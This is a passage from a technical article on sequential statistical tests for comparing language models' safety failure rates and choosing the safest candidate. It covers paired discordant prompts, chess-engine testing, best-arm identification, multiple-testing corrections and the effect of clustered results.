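The saving depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts. The table keeps A's failure rate at 2% and B's at 5% and varies the overlap. The number of prompts needed is ln 20 divided by the average evidence per prompt. That average is the share of discordant prompts times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of θ from ½.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Discordant prompts needed | Total prompts needed |
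|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent failures) | 1.9% | 4.9% | 29.7 | 437 |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15.5 | 311 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 9.5 | 237 |
| 2% (B fails whenever A does) | 0% | 3% | 4.3 | 144 |

These figures ignore overshoot and assume the team guessed θ correctly. Overshoot raises the first total to about 460. In the last row, the team needs five whole discordant prompts, and must run 167 prompts on average to find them.

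If the two models fail independently, pairing the prompts barely reduces the number of responses needed, since the projection test on separate prompts also needs about 440 pairs. If their failures overlap completely, pairing cuts that number by two-thirds, because prompts on which both models fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors on multiple-choice questions, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If this also holds for unsafe responses, pairing should help most when a team compares two versions of one model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing reduces the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 6% to 4% in one case and from 11% to 8% in another. The required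 sample size varies with the inverse square of the difference, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed to detect a given gap. Averaging several responses per question lowers the detectable differences further, to 1–2% and 2–4%.

Tests take longer when failure rates are lower. If A fails on 0.2% of prompts and B on 0.5%, and their failures are independent, the comparison takes about 4,500 prompts, because prompts on which exactly one model fails are about ten times rarer than at failure rates of 2% and 5%.

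### What the discordant prompts leave out

Suppose that in 1,000 prompts, A alone fails on two and B alone fails on 14. The mixture ratio is then above 20, so the team can declare A safer. A's overall failure rate is 0.2% if the candidates never fail together, but 10.2% if they both fail on another 100 prompts. The evidence that A is safer is the same in both cases, so the comparison can't show that either candidate is below the 5% limit. To test A against that limit, the team has to count all of A's failures and run the single-model test, which it can do with the same graded responses.

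The value of θ also doesn't determine the gap between the models' failure rates, which is the share of discordant prompts times 1 − 2θ. With θ at 0.28, A is 3 percentage points safer if 6.8% of prompts are discordant, but 0.03 points safer if 0.068% are. A team that cares only about gaps above a certain size therefore has to set its indifference zone on the difference in failure rates, not on θ alone.

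### Fishtest: paired games between chess programs

The developers of the chess program Stockfish have used sequential tests for more than a decade to decide which changes to keep. Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, and a server called Fishtest collects the results. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the method, a generalised SPRT on pairs of games.

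The two games in a pair start from the same opening with the colours swapped, so neither version benefits from an opening that favours White. A pair has five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins. Two draws count the same as a win and a loss, and either result resembles a prompt on which two candidate models agree.

The null and alternative hypotheses each specify the difference in playing strength, but not the probabilities of the five outcomes. The test estimates these probabilities by maximum likelihood, separately under each hypothesis. The earlier GLR test exceeded its error limit because it also estimated the effect size from the data. Fishtest fixes the effect size under both hypotheses, so it is much less likely to exceed its limit in this way. Its guarantee is still asymptotic, meaning the test behaves like an SPRT as the allowed error probabilities approach zero.

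Developers state the two hypotheses in normalised Elo, a variant of the rating scale for chess players. It divides the advantage of one program over the other by a standard deviation per game, calculated from the scores of the pairs, so that the expected length of a test depends only on the hypotheses and not on how often games are drawn. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual bounds for the two hypotheses. A change meant to make Stockfish stronger has to pass a test of 0 against 2 points in fast games, then 0.5 against 2.5 in slower ones. For a simplification of the code, developers only need evidence that it does little harm, so the bounds are −1.75 and 0.25. Developers of weaker programs use wider bounds, such as 0 and 10, because they are looking for larger gains. The bounds are −1.5 and 4.5 in *sprt and margin of error*, a forum thread by Ajedrecista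 and Linscott from Fishtest's early years.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a typical successful change, which passed its first test after 89,472 games and its second after 95,880. The tests used Wald's thresholds for 5% errors in each direction, ±2.94. In the first test, the new version won 23,291 games and lost 22,895, an advantage of about 1.5 ordinary Elo points.

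In this record, about 51% of the pairs were tied. The variance of a pair's total score was 0.133, compared with the 0.258 expected if its two games had been independent, so analysing the games individually would have required almost twice as many.

The log-likelihood ratio is easy to check with the large-sample approximation

N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2).

Here N is the number of games, t is the average score above one half divided by the standard deviation per game, and t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses. The standard deviation per game is the square root of half the variance of a pair's total score, which is √(0.133/2), or about 0.258. One normalised Elo point is about 1/347 of a standard deviation, so gains of 0 and 2 points give t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 0.00576. The average score was 0.00221 above one half, so t is 0.0086 and the formula gives 2.94, which matches the recorded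 value. By the same approximation, a test of 0 against 2 points needs about 160,000 games on average if the true gain is 0 or 2, and about 260,000 if it is 1.

The number of games needed varies widely between tests. A change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) passed tests of 21,424 and 33,410 games, played at a very slow pace. A simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) took 517,472 fast games and then 95,430 slower ones. It passed the first test despite losing 304 more games than it won, because the test checked only whether the loss in strength was tolerable. In a safety evaluation, such a test would allow the gradual rise in risk described earlier.

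*Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (Next Chess Move, 2025) records a change that passed its test after 134,144 fast games but failed a second test after 75,360 slower ones. The second test may have caught a false positive, or the change may help only in fast play. Either way, the first result did not carry over to slower games.

An asymptotic guarantee is reasonable for Fishtest, where even a quick test includes thousands of unbalanced pairs. But a comparison of two safe language models may end after five discordant prompts. With so few, there is little reason to trust a large-sample approximation, and the exact calculation is just as easy.

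### Computing the boundary for two unknown rates

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) works with far smaller samples. It compares policies, the programs that control a robot. Studies of these policies typically run only 10 to 60 trials because a person often has to reset the scene after each one. The paper's null hypothesis is that a new policy succeeds no more often than the old one, with both success rates unknown.

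Their test, STEP, keeps both unknowns and calculates the stopping boundary numerically. The evaluator first chooses α and a maximum number of trials. Before any trial takes place, a computer works forward from the first:

1. It takes a grid of cases in which both policies have the same success rate, since these are the hardest cases in the null.
2. For each case, it calculates the probability of every pair of success counts among runs that have not yet stopped.
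3. It makes the set of counts at which the test declares the new policy better as large as possible, while keeping the total error so far within a set allowance in every case on the grid.
4. It moves to the next trial and repeats the calculation.

The third step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The allowance grows by the same amount with each trial, which is 0.01 percentage points if α is 5% and the maximum is 500 trials. To be able to conclude that the old policy is better, the evaluator runs the same test with the policies swapped.

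Snyder and colleagues compare STEP with Lai's test, which treats average success rates as normally distributed, and with an e-process by Rosanne Turner and Peter Grünwald. They also run an SPRT using the true rates, which no real evaluator could know. The table gives the number of trials per policy on three simulated tasks, with an α of 1% for each.

| Task | Success rates | E-process | Lai | STEP | SPRT with known rates |
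|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 33 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 192 | 125 | 131 | 128 |
| Stack a cube | 0% and 3.0% | 329 | 417 | 225 | 135 |
| Total | | 554 | 578 | 392 | 289 |

STEP needs 32% fewer trials in total than Lai's test and 29% fewer than the e-process. Most of the reduction comes from the cube task, where both success rates are close to zero, as failure rates are in a safety evaluation. However, each figure comes from a single recorded series of trials, so the order of the results could have affected it considerably. On a physical robot, none of the methods could distinguish success rates of 59% and 68% with 100 trials per policy.

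STEP's main drawback is that the evaluator has to set the maximum number of trials in advance, whereas an e-process can continue indefinitely. STEP also calculates its boundary as if the two policies' results were independent, so it is not designed to use the failures the two policies share.

N-SCORE, a later test from *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), does use the difference on each trial. It multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is chosen using earlier results. If the scores are only 0 or 1, this is the discordant-prompt test, with ξ equal to 1 − 2θ. For safety, the scores could be severity-weighted losses.

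Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks considerably reduced the number of trials needed. On five simulated robot tasks, N-SCORE took 598 trials in total with partial credit, STEP took 1,280 with only success or failure, and the fixed plan took 2,000. On artificial yes-or-no data, STEP needed the fewest trials, averaging 95 compared with 118 to 122 for N-SCORE.

### Ranking language models by human preference

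*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi et al., 2026) applies a similar test to human preferences. A person reads two models' responses to a prompt and chooses the better one. Each model has an e-process that starts at 1. After each choice, the preferred model's e-process is multiplied by 2ν and the other's by 2(1 − ν), where ν is an estimate of the better model's win rate based on earlier judgements. The test stops when either e-process reaches 1/α. If the models might be exactly equal, the threshold must be 2/α to keep the chance of declaring either one the winner at or below α.

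The method also chooses which prompts to show. A language model predicts which response people will prefer on each prompt, and the method favours prompts likely to add evidence for the model that is ahead. Without correction, this would bias the comparison, so the method weights each result by the prompt's probability in the target population divided by its probability of selection. A prompt that is twice as likely to be selected as it is to occur in the target population gets a weight of one half. The weighting preserves the error guarantee even if the predictions are poor.

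Choosing prompts in this way brought only a modest gain. It needed fewer judgements than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials across three data sets. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcome did worse than random selection on all three, needing fewer judgements in only 12% to 38% of trials. A prompt on which people split evenly provides little evidence about which model is better.

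To rank many models, the procedure passes the pairwise verdicts to a standard sorting algorithm and allows a larger error on pairs that need many judgements to separate. With quicksort, it used 9.7%, 21.8% and 6.8% of the available judgements on the three data sets. The rankings agreed with 61.0%, 59.3% and 74.7% of the preferences, compared with 62.6%, 59.8% and 75.0% for a standard method that used all the data. With the same error limit for every pair, the procedure used 15.0%, 29.7% and 11.5% of the judgements, so most of the reduction comes from early stopping and sorting.

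Human preferences can also form cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with every comparison. Failure rates on a common population of prompts can't form cycles, because each candidate has a single rate.

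## Choosing among several candidates

With three or more candidates, the team doesn't know beforehand which comparison will matter. It picks the leader, the candidate with the lowest observed failure rate, from the same results it then uses as evidence, and which candidate leads depends partly on luck. If ten candidates all fail 5% of the time, any particular one has a 12% chance of failing at most twice in 100 prompts, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will. Each extra candidate also adds a chance of error, because it might have a lower observed failure rate than the safest one by luck.

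The team limits the total probability of choosing a wrong candidate, δ, to 5% in this example. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification because each candidate resembles a slot machine arm with an unknown success rate.

### A GLR rule for K candidates

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, use the generalised likelihood ratio to decide when to stop:

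1. Grade a response, update the observed failure rates and find the leader.
2. For each challenger, compute the evidence against the claim that it is at least as safe as the leader.
3. Take the smallest of these K − 1 values.
4. If it exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), where t is the number of responses from all candidates together, stop and choose the leader. Otherwise, send another prompt.

The evidence in step 2 is a log-likelihood ratio. Its numerator uses the observed rates. Its denominator uses the best-fitting rates that satisfy the claim, and these give both candidates their pooled rate, p̂. For a leader A and a challenger B, the evidence is

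n_A × KL(p̂_A, p̂) + n_B × KL(p̂_B, p̂),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of responses. The table shows the calculation for three candidates.

| Candidate | Prompts | Failures | Observed rate | Evidence that A is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | – |
| B | 1,720 | 86 | 5% | 12.9 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 10% | 14.2 |

The smallest value, 12.9, exceeds the threshold of 12.7 after 3,920 responses, so the team stops and chooses A. With half as many prompts and the same observed rates, the smallest value would have been 6.4 and the threshold 12.0.

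*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to duels, in which each result records only which of two language models gave the better response.

### Why the error stays below δ

Suppose B is the safest candidate. The team can choose A only if the evidence for A over B crosses the threshold at some point. At most K − 1 candidates can be wrongly chosen this way, so limiting the probability for each to δ/(K − 1) keeps the total probability of a wrong choice at or below δ.

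When the evidence for A crosses its threshold, the results are at least 2t(K − 1)/δ times as probable under the observed rates as under the true rates, because the true rates satisfy the claim that the test rejects. As with one model, the change-of-measure argument fails because the probabilities in the likelihood ratio's numerator can add up to more than 1.

Garivier and Kaufmann replace the numerator with a mixture, whose probabilities do add up to 1. For n responses from one candidate, the best-fitting likelihood is at most 2√n times their mixture. For two candidates, the factors multiply to 4√(n_A × n_B), which is at most 2t. The 2t in the threshold offsets this factor and keeps the error probability at or below δ/(K − 1).

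The guarantee holds however the team divides its prompts among the candidates, as long as each decision uses only earlier results, though a poor division makes the run longer.

### The fewest evaluations any method can use

Garivier and Kaufmann also prove a lower bound on the average number of evaluations. Suppose A fails 2% of the time and B 5%. A method with δ = 5% must choose A in at least 95% of runs. If the rates were different and B were the safer one, the same method could choose A in at most 5% of runs. The results therefore have to carry enough information to tell the two situations apart. The average log-likelihood ratio between them must be at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a 95% chance from a 5% chance, which is

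0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65.

By Wald's identity, this average is the expected number of responses from each candidate times the divergence per response. If q_A and q_B are the rates in the other situation, then

E[n_A] × KL(2%, q_A) + E[n_B] × KL(5%, q_B) ≥ 2.65.

This must hold for every pair of rates that makes B the safer candidate. The hardest pairs to rule out are those in which B is barely safer, with both rates close to a common value between 2% and 5%. The team can divide the prompts between the candidates to make the hardest pair as easy as possible to rule out. With two candidates, the best division makes the common value equally far from both true rates. That value is 3.39%, with a divergence of 0.003455 from either rate. Dividing 2.65 by 0.003455 gives a minimum of 767 evaluations, of which A should get about 411 and B about 356. An equal division raises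 the minimum only to 771.

These figures assume that the team draws prompts separately for each candidate. If the team sends the same prompts to both candidates and their failures overlap, a paired test can need fewer prompts.

A third candidate changes the minimum by an amount that depends on how close it is to the leader.

| True failure rates of A, B, C | Fewest evaluations, best division | Best shares for A, B, C | Fewest evaluations, equal division |
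|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, – | 767 | 54%, 46%, – | 771 |
| 2%, 5%, 10% | 804 | 51%, 44%, 5% | 1,156 |
| 2%, 5%, 5% | 1,090 | 45%, 27%, 27% | 1,156 |

A candidate with a 10% failure rate needs about 37 prompts, because its failures soon rule it out. Equal division would give it 385. In all three rows, A gets the largest share of prompts because its results count in every comparison. Under the best division, the evidence against every challenger grows at the same rate.

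### Learning the division during the run

The best share of prompts for each candidate depends on failure rates the team doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates these rates from the results so far and sends the next prompt to the candidate furthest below its target share. With this rule alone, a safe model that failed on its first prompt could be left untested from then on. Track-and-Stop therefore always tests a candidate that has had fewer than √t − K/2 prompts, where t is the number of responses so far and K is the number of candidates. With three candidates and 3,600 responses, this minimum is 58.5.

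As δ approaches zero, the ratio of Track-and-Stop's average length to the lower bound tends to 1. But at δ = 5%, with rates of 2% and 5%, the evidence grows by at most 0.003455 per evaluation on average, so it reaches the threshold after about 3,420 evaluations, 4.5 times the bound. Garivier and Kaufmann suggest a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which would end this run after about 1,480 evaluations. In their simulations, even this threshold was stricter than necessary, but they had no proof that it keeps the error probability below δ.

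Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, took the published accuracies of 34 image classifiers and simulated each evaluation as a random draw with that chance of success. The best two classifiers differ by 1.6 percentage points. The lower bound on the average number of evaluations is the problem's characteristic time, here 3,481 evaluations, multiplied by a term that depends on δ. At δ = 10% that term is 1.76, so any valid method needs at least about 6,100 evaluations on average. For 11 language models on a set of exam questions, the characteristic time is 5,602 evaluations and the minimum at the same δ is about 9,800.

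With the proven threshold and δ = 10%, Track-and-Stop and a similar adaptive method took 9 to 15 times the minimum number of evaluations on these two problems, which meant at least 55,000 evaluations to find the best classifier. Most of the excess came from the strict threshold rather than from a poor division of samples. The extra evidence hardly changed with δ, while the minimum grew as δ shrank, so at δ = one in a million the runs took only about two to three times the minimum. Across values of δ in this range, only one of 20,000 runs chose the wrong model, and it used the unproven threshold.

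Balsubramani also shows that forced testing can use a large share of the samples in short runs with many candidates. It used 20% to 35% of the samples on data from a field trial of 22 oat varieties, where the characteristic time was only 48 plots, but less than 4% for the classifiers and language models.

### Ties and tolerances

The lower bound grows rapidly as the failure rates of the two safest candidates get closer. It is about 18,600 evaluations for rates of 2% and 2.5%, and infinite for equal rates, because there is no safer model to identify. A run comparing two equally safe models could therefore use the whole budget even though either choice would be right.

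Suppose the team sets a tolerance, accepting any candidate whose failure rate is less than three percentage points above that of the safest. For each challenger, the team must then refute the claim that it is safer than the leader by at least three points. Evidence against this claim accumulates even when the two are tied, so the evaluation can still stop. The same threshold works because the proof requires only that the claim be true whenever the choice is wrong.

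If two candidates both fail 2% of the time, a run with a tolerance of three percentage points ends after about 2,400 evaluations. A tolerance of one point takes about 22,000, because the number of evaluations grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance. A lower bound by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis, which Balsubramani restates, shows that having more nearly tied candidates also requires more evaluations.

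Ties between challengers can upset the division of samples, though the problem is still solvable. Garivier and Kaufmann point out that without forced testing, a tie for second place can leave a positive probability that Track-and-Stop never ends. Forced testing doesn't always prevent very long runs. When Balsubramani extended Track-and-Stop to finding the best three of the 34 classifiers, two models were tied just below third place, and 7 of 200 runs reached the cap on their length at each of two values of δ. A simpler method, which at each step samples only the two models that are currently hardest to separate, finished every run.

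A team that wants a ranking can leave close candidates unranked. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues contrast their full ranking with the partial ordering that Gu and colleagues produce using e-processes.

### Lorden's matrix of tests for known rates

Choosing takes far less data if the possible failure rates are known. Suppose the team knows that one of three candidates fails 2% of the time and the other two fail 5% of the time, but not which is which. There are then three simple hypotheses, one for each candidate that could be the safest. Gary Lorden studied a test that tracks the likelihood ratio for every ordered pair of hypotheses and accepts a hypothesis when its ratios to all the others reach a threshold. With K hypotheses, a threshold of (K − 1)/δ keeps the chance of a wrong choice to at most δ, so a threshold of 40 keeps it to at most 5% here.

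If every candidate gets one prompt per round, this test only requires counting failures. Each extra failure by B multiplies the ratio in favour of A by (0.05 × 0.98)/(0.02 × 0.95), or about 2.58, so four extra failures bring it to about 44. The team therefore stops as soon as one candidate has at least four fewer failures than each of the others. Each comparison takes about 130 rounds on average, so a run with three candidates needs around 400 evaluations or somewhat more. The GLR rule would need about 5,300, even with the best division of evaluations among them.

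The saving depends on the assumed failure rates being right. If two candidates instead fail 20% and 23% of the time, they are still three points apart, but the safer one will much more often be the first to have four more failures than the other. The same rule would then choose the less safe model 33% of the time. Lorden's test suits problems with a known list of possibilities, which a team comparing new models rarely has.

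### Eliminating candidates one at a time

A team can also send every remaining candidate one prompt per round and drop a candidate once the evidence shows that another is safer. With the GLR threshold and rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, this method would drop C after about 370 rounds and finish after about 4,060 evaluations in total. Dividing the evaluations among the candidates in the best proportions would reduce the total to about 3,830.

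The loss can be larger. Garivier and Kaufmann compared the methods in 3,000 simulated runs at δ = 10%, where the goal was to find the arm with the highest success rate.

| Success rates | Track-and-Stop | Elimination with GLR evidence | Elimination with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 43%, 40% | 3,968–4,052 | 4,516 | 9,590 |
| 30%, 21%, 20%, 19%, 18% | 1,370–1,406 | 3,078 | 3,334 |

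The ranges cover two versions of Track-and-Stop. In the second problem, the leader has four similar challengers and should get 34% of the samples, while the closest challenger should get 25%. Elimination can't match this split because it tests the last two candidates equally often.

With elimination, all remaining language models answer the same prompts, an advantage that these simulations leave out. The team can therefore use the e-processes for discordant prompts instead of the GLR. The team needs one e-process for each ordered pair of models and a correction for the number of comparisons.

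With a Bonferroni correction for K candidates, the team has to guard only against the K − 1 comparisons in which a worse candidate could eliminate the safest one. The threshold is therefore (K − 1)/δ, which at δ = 0.05 is 40 for three candidates and 180 for ten. If failures are independent and the team correctly guesses their rates as 2% and 5%, the test needs 437 prompts with two candidates, 538 with three and 758 with ten. The correction adds relatively few prompts because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

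With C at 10%, the whole run would take about 1,200 evaluations, not counting overshoot, which is less than a third of what the GLR rule needs. Using a mixture avoids the guess but takes slightly more evaluations. Paired elimination is therefore the better choice for a handful of language models, unless the models cost very different amounts to run or most prompts have to go to the leader for some other reason.

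A complete ranking needs a stricter correction, because a mistake about any pair counts. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and a plain Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to 900. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces SERPANT, a method for this problem. It runs an e-process for each pair of models, based on which response people prefer, and limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim. This limit holds no matter when evaluators check the results. SERPANT chooses each comparison as a tournament would, using past results to concentrate on models that are hard to separate. It can also identify only the best few models, which avoids the extra comparisons needed to rank the rest.

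### Predicting results to save evaluations

A team with hundreds of candidates may be able to predict many results instead of collecting them. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) does this with a method called PULSE. It learns from older models which questions tend to have related scores, then uses a new model's first answers to predict its scores on the rest.

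Such predictions can be biased, so PULSE corrects them. Each time a model answers a new randomly chosen question, the method multiplies the prediction error by the number of questions still unanswered and adds the result to the model's estimated total. On average, this cancels the bias, however poor the predictions are. Good predictions also reduce the estimate's variance, and with optimal weighting, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and true scores would roughly halve it.

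Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on two collections of questions, with groups of 1,000 language models and gaps of one to three percentage points between the best two. They compared it with UCB-E, which makes no predictions and gives the next batch of questions to the model with the highest plausible score. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. A version of PULSE that used its predictions without correcting them did worse than both.

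PULSE has no stopping rule. The team fixes an evaluation budget, uses it up and chooses the model with the highest estimate. The researchers could tell when accuracy had reached 95% because they already had every model's complete scores, which a team testing new models would not have. The theoretical guarantee requires a setting whose permitted range depends on the gaps between models, which are unknown. The experiments scored correct answers, but rare safety failures may be harder to predict from other models' results.

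### Certifying candidates against a limit

The safest candidate may still be above the limit, and testing several candidates against the limit also calls for a correction. Adaptive learn-then-test, which Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024 and presented at ICML in 2025, handles many such tests together. The original learn-then-test method evaluates every candidate in one batch. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains that the adaptive version works in rounds, so it can drop weak candidates early and stop sooner. Farzaneh and Simeone give the steps:

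1. Start an e-process at 1 for each candidate's test against the limit.
2. Use the results so far to choose which candidates to test in this round.
3. Update their e-processes.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests to find the certified set, the candidates that now pass.
5. Stop if the set is good enough, or begin another round.

In step 4, the user can limit either of two error rates. The first is the family-wise error rate, the probability that the certified set contains any unsafe candidate. With a Bonferroni correction, limiting this rate to 5% across K candidates requires each e-process to reach 20K. In the jailbreak example, a model that never fails would pass an SPRT with a 2% alternative after 97 prompts if it were the only candidate, 132 if there were three candidates, and 171 if there were ten.

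The false discovery rate is the average share of unsafe candidates in the certified set, counted as zero when the set is empty. Limiting it to 5% is less strict than limiting the family-wise error rate to 5%. The usual procedure for e-values certifies m of ten candidates if each has reached 200/m, so four candidates with values of 50 would all pass. Limiting the false discovery rate is reasonable for a shortlist that people will examine further. A team that will deploy one model from the set should limit the family-wise error rate instead. If the team chooses the most helpful model and that model is unsafe, the team will deploy an unsafe model even if only a small share of the set is unsafe.

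A team that wants the safest acceptable candidate can avoid the correction by first finding the safest one, then testing only that one against the limit on fresh prompts. Because the team chose the candidate before seeing these results, the ordinary threshold of 20 applies, and 97 safe responses in a row are enough. If that candidate doesn't pass, the team can't then test the runner-up at the same threshold, because each further test adds another chance of passing an unsafe model.

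## When results are dependent or change during the run

The SPRT's thresholds assume that results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Results are not independent when they share a cause, such as the same prompt, the same prompt template or the same text that questions are about. In a conversation, a model that gives in on the third turn is more likely to give in on the fourth. Runs of AI agents can also share tools and servers. If a search tool stops working for ten minutes, every run that needs it then ends early, and the judge may grade them all as safe. Statisticians call each such group of results a cluster.

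Results are not identically distributed if the failure rate changes during the run. This can happen when the prompts are sorted by topic or difficulty, or when a company updates the hosted model, the judge or the test software partway through.

### How clustering inflates the error

Suppose the team collects m responses to each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The variance of the failure count is then

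D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be with independent responses. Survey statisticians call D the design effect. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5.

An SPRT that ignores the clusters adds up log-likelihood ratios as usual, but its running total now varies more than the threshold allows for. When the two hypotheses are close together, the total behaves roughly like Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Under the null it drifts downwards by μ per response with variance σ², and the chance that it ever climbs to a height a is exp(−2μa/σ²). With independent responses, μ is about half of σ², so this chance is e^(−a), and a threshold of ln(1/α) gives an error of α. Clustering leaves the drift unchanged and multiplies the variance by D. The error becomes

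e^(−a/D) = α^(1/D).

A nominal 5% turns into 22% at D = 2 and 58% at D = 5.5.

The approximation assumes small steps, unlimited sampling and no rejection boundary, but a direct calculation for the jailbreak example gives a similar result. Suppose a model fails on 5% of responses overall, but each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt. The team collects ten responses per prompt and, after each prompt, updates an SPRT of 5% against 2% with a threshold of 20. All ten responses to a prompt are safe 86% of the time, compared with 60% if responses were independent. In 23% of runs, the model has no failures in the first ten prompts, which is enough to pass. If the team never rejects a model, this one eventually passes in 52% to 55% of runs. A rejection boundary set for a β of 10% lowers this to about 42%,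 still more than eight times the allowed error.

### How much clustering benchmarks contain

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which makes D about 9.3. D was 3.5 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.2 on RACE-H, another reading test.

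Repeated sampling can have a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge the same answers ten times each. On the main set of items, the correlations between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. When the correlation ρ is this high, more repetition adds little, because the effective number of independent judgements can never exceed 1/ρ. For the most correlated judge under the standard prompt, going from ten judgements to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

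Results can be even more dependent when questions come from templates. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, come from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the whole benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions.

The last column of the table applies the formula α^(1/D) to these measurements.

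| What the results share | Source | D | Approximate error for a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage (RACE-H) | Miller | 1.2 | 8% |
| A maths question in ten languages | Miller | 3.5 | 43% |
| An item judged ten times, least correlated judge | Zhang and Martinez | 5.5 | 58% |
| A prompt answered 20 times | *Who Gets Named* | 5.9 | 60% |
| A passage (DROP) | Miller | 9.3 | 72% |
| A maintenance rule | *DiagnosticIQ* | About 40 | 93% |

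These data sets mostly measure accuracy, and failures on harmful requests may cluster more or less strongly than wrong answers do. The formula is also crude for the last row, where a model would pass after three rules without a failure.

Paired comparisons can be clustered too. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped exam questions by subject, the median D for the difference between two models was 1.88. Two of the nine pairs had values of 31.5 and 6.7, because the gap between those models came mainly from particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

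Clustering has almost no effect in some datasets. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a site where people enter their own prompts and compare two models' answers. Hardly any prompt appears twice, and allowing for clusters changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly all pairs of models. Because the effect differs between datasets, the team has to estimate D from its own prompts.

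### Treating a cluster as one observation

The safest fix is to count each cluster once. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, develops sequential tests that update only after a cluster is complete and make no assumption about how the results inside it are related. For general clusters of varying size, the guarantee is asymptotic, so the test needs many clusters. *CAQ* (2026) compares a clustered sequential test with one that ignores clusters, using simulations with about ten results per cluster. The false-positive rate of the test that ignores clusters rises with the correlation within them, while the clustered test's rate stays below its 5% limit.

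Failure shares allow an exact version. For a single response, the SPRT of 5% against 2% multiplies the ratio by

1 + 0.632 × (0.05 − x),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response. The team can put the share of failures in the whole cluster in place of x. If the clusters are independent and the average share is 5% or more, the average multiplier is still at most 1, whatever happens inside a cluster, so Ville's inequality applies. Each cluster then has equal weight. If one template has 50 prompts and another has five, the team is testing the average rate per template, which may differ from the rate per prompt.

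Ten safe responses to one prompt now count only as much as one, but a single failure among ten responses multiplies the ratio by 0.97 instead of 0.40, so repeated samples still help with a model that fails occasionally. The table compares the options for a model that never fails, using a threshold of 20.

| Method | Prompts needed | Responses needed | When the 5% limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten responses per prompt, treated as independent | 10 | 100 | Only if the correlation is zero |
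| Ten per prompt, modelled with a correlation of 0.5 | 34 | 340 | If the model of the dependence is right |
| Ten per prompt, log-evidence divided by 5.5 | 53 | 530 | Approximately, if D is right |
| Ten per prompt, averaged | 97 | 970 | For any dependence within a prompt |
| One response per prompt | 97 | 97 | If the prompts are independent |

A team with plenty of fresh prompts should collect one response to each. Repeated samples make more sense when good prompts are scarce. Even then, any valid method that allows for complete dependence between responses to the same prompt still needs at least the 59 prompts calculated earlier, because a model may always fail on 5% of prompts and never on the rest.

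### Putting the prompts in random order

Shuffling the prompts before the run takes almost no effort and prevents the errors that a sorted list can cause. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of the first 1,000 prompts in a list and on 9.5% of the next 1,000. Its overall failure rate is 5%, and it should hardly ever pass. If the team works down the list, the SPRT passes it in more than 99% of runs because the early failure rate is so low.

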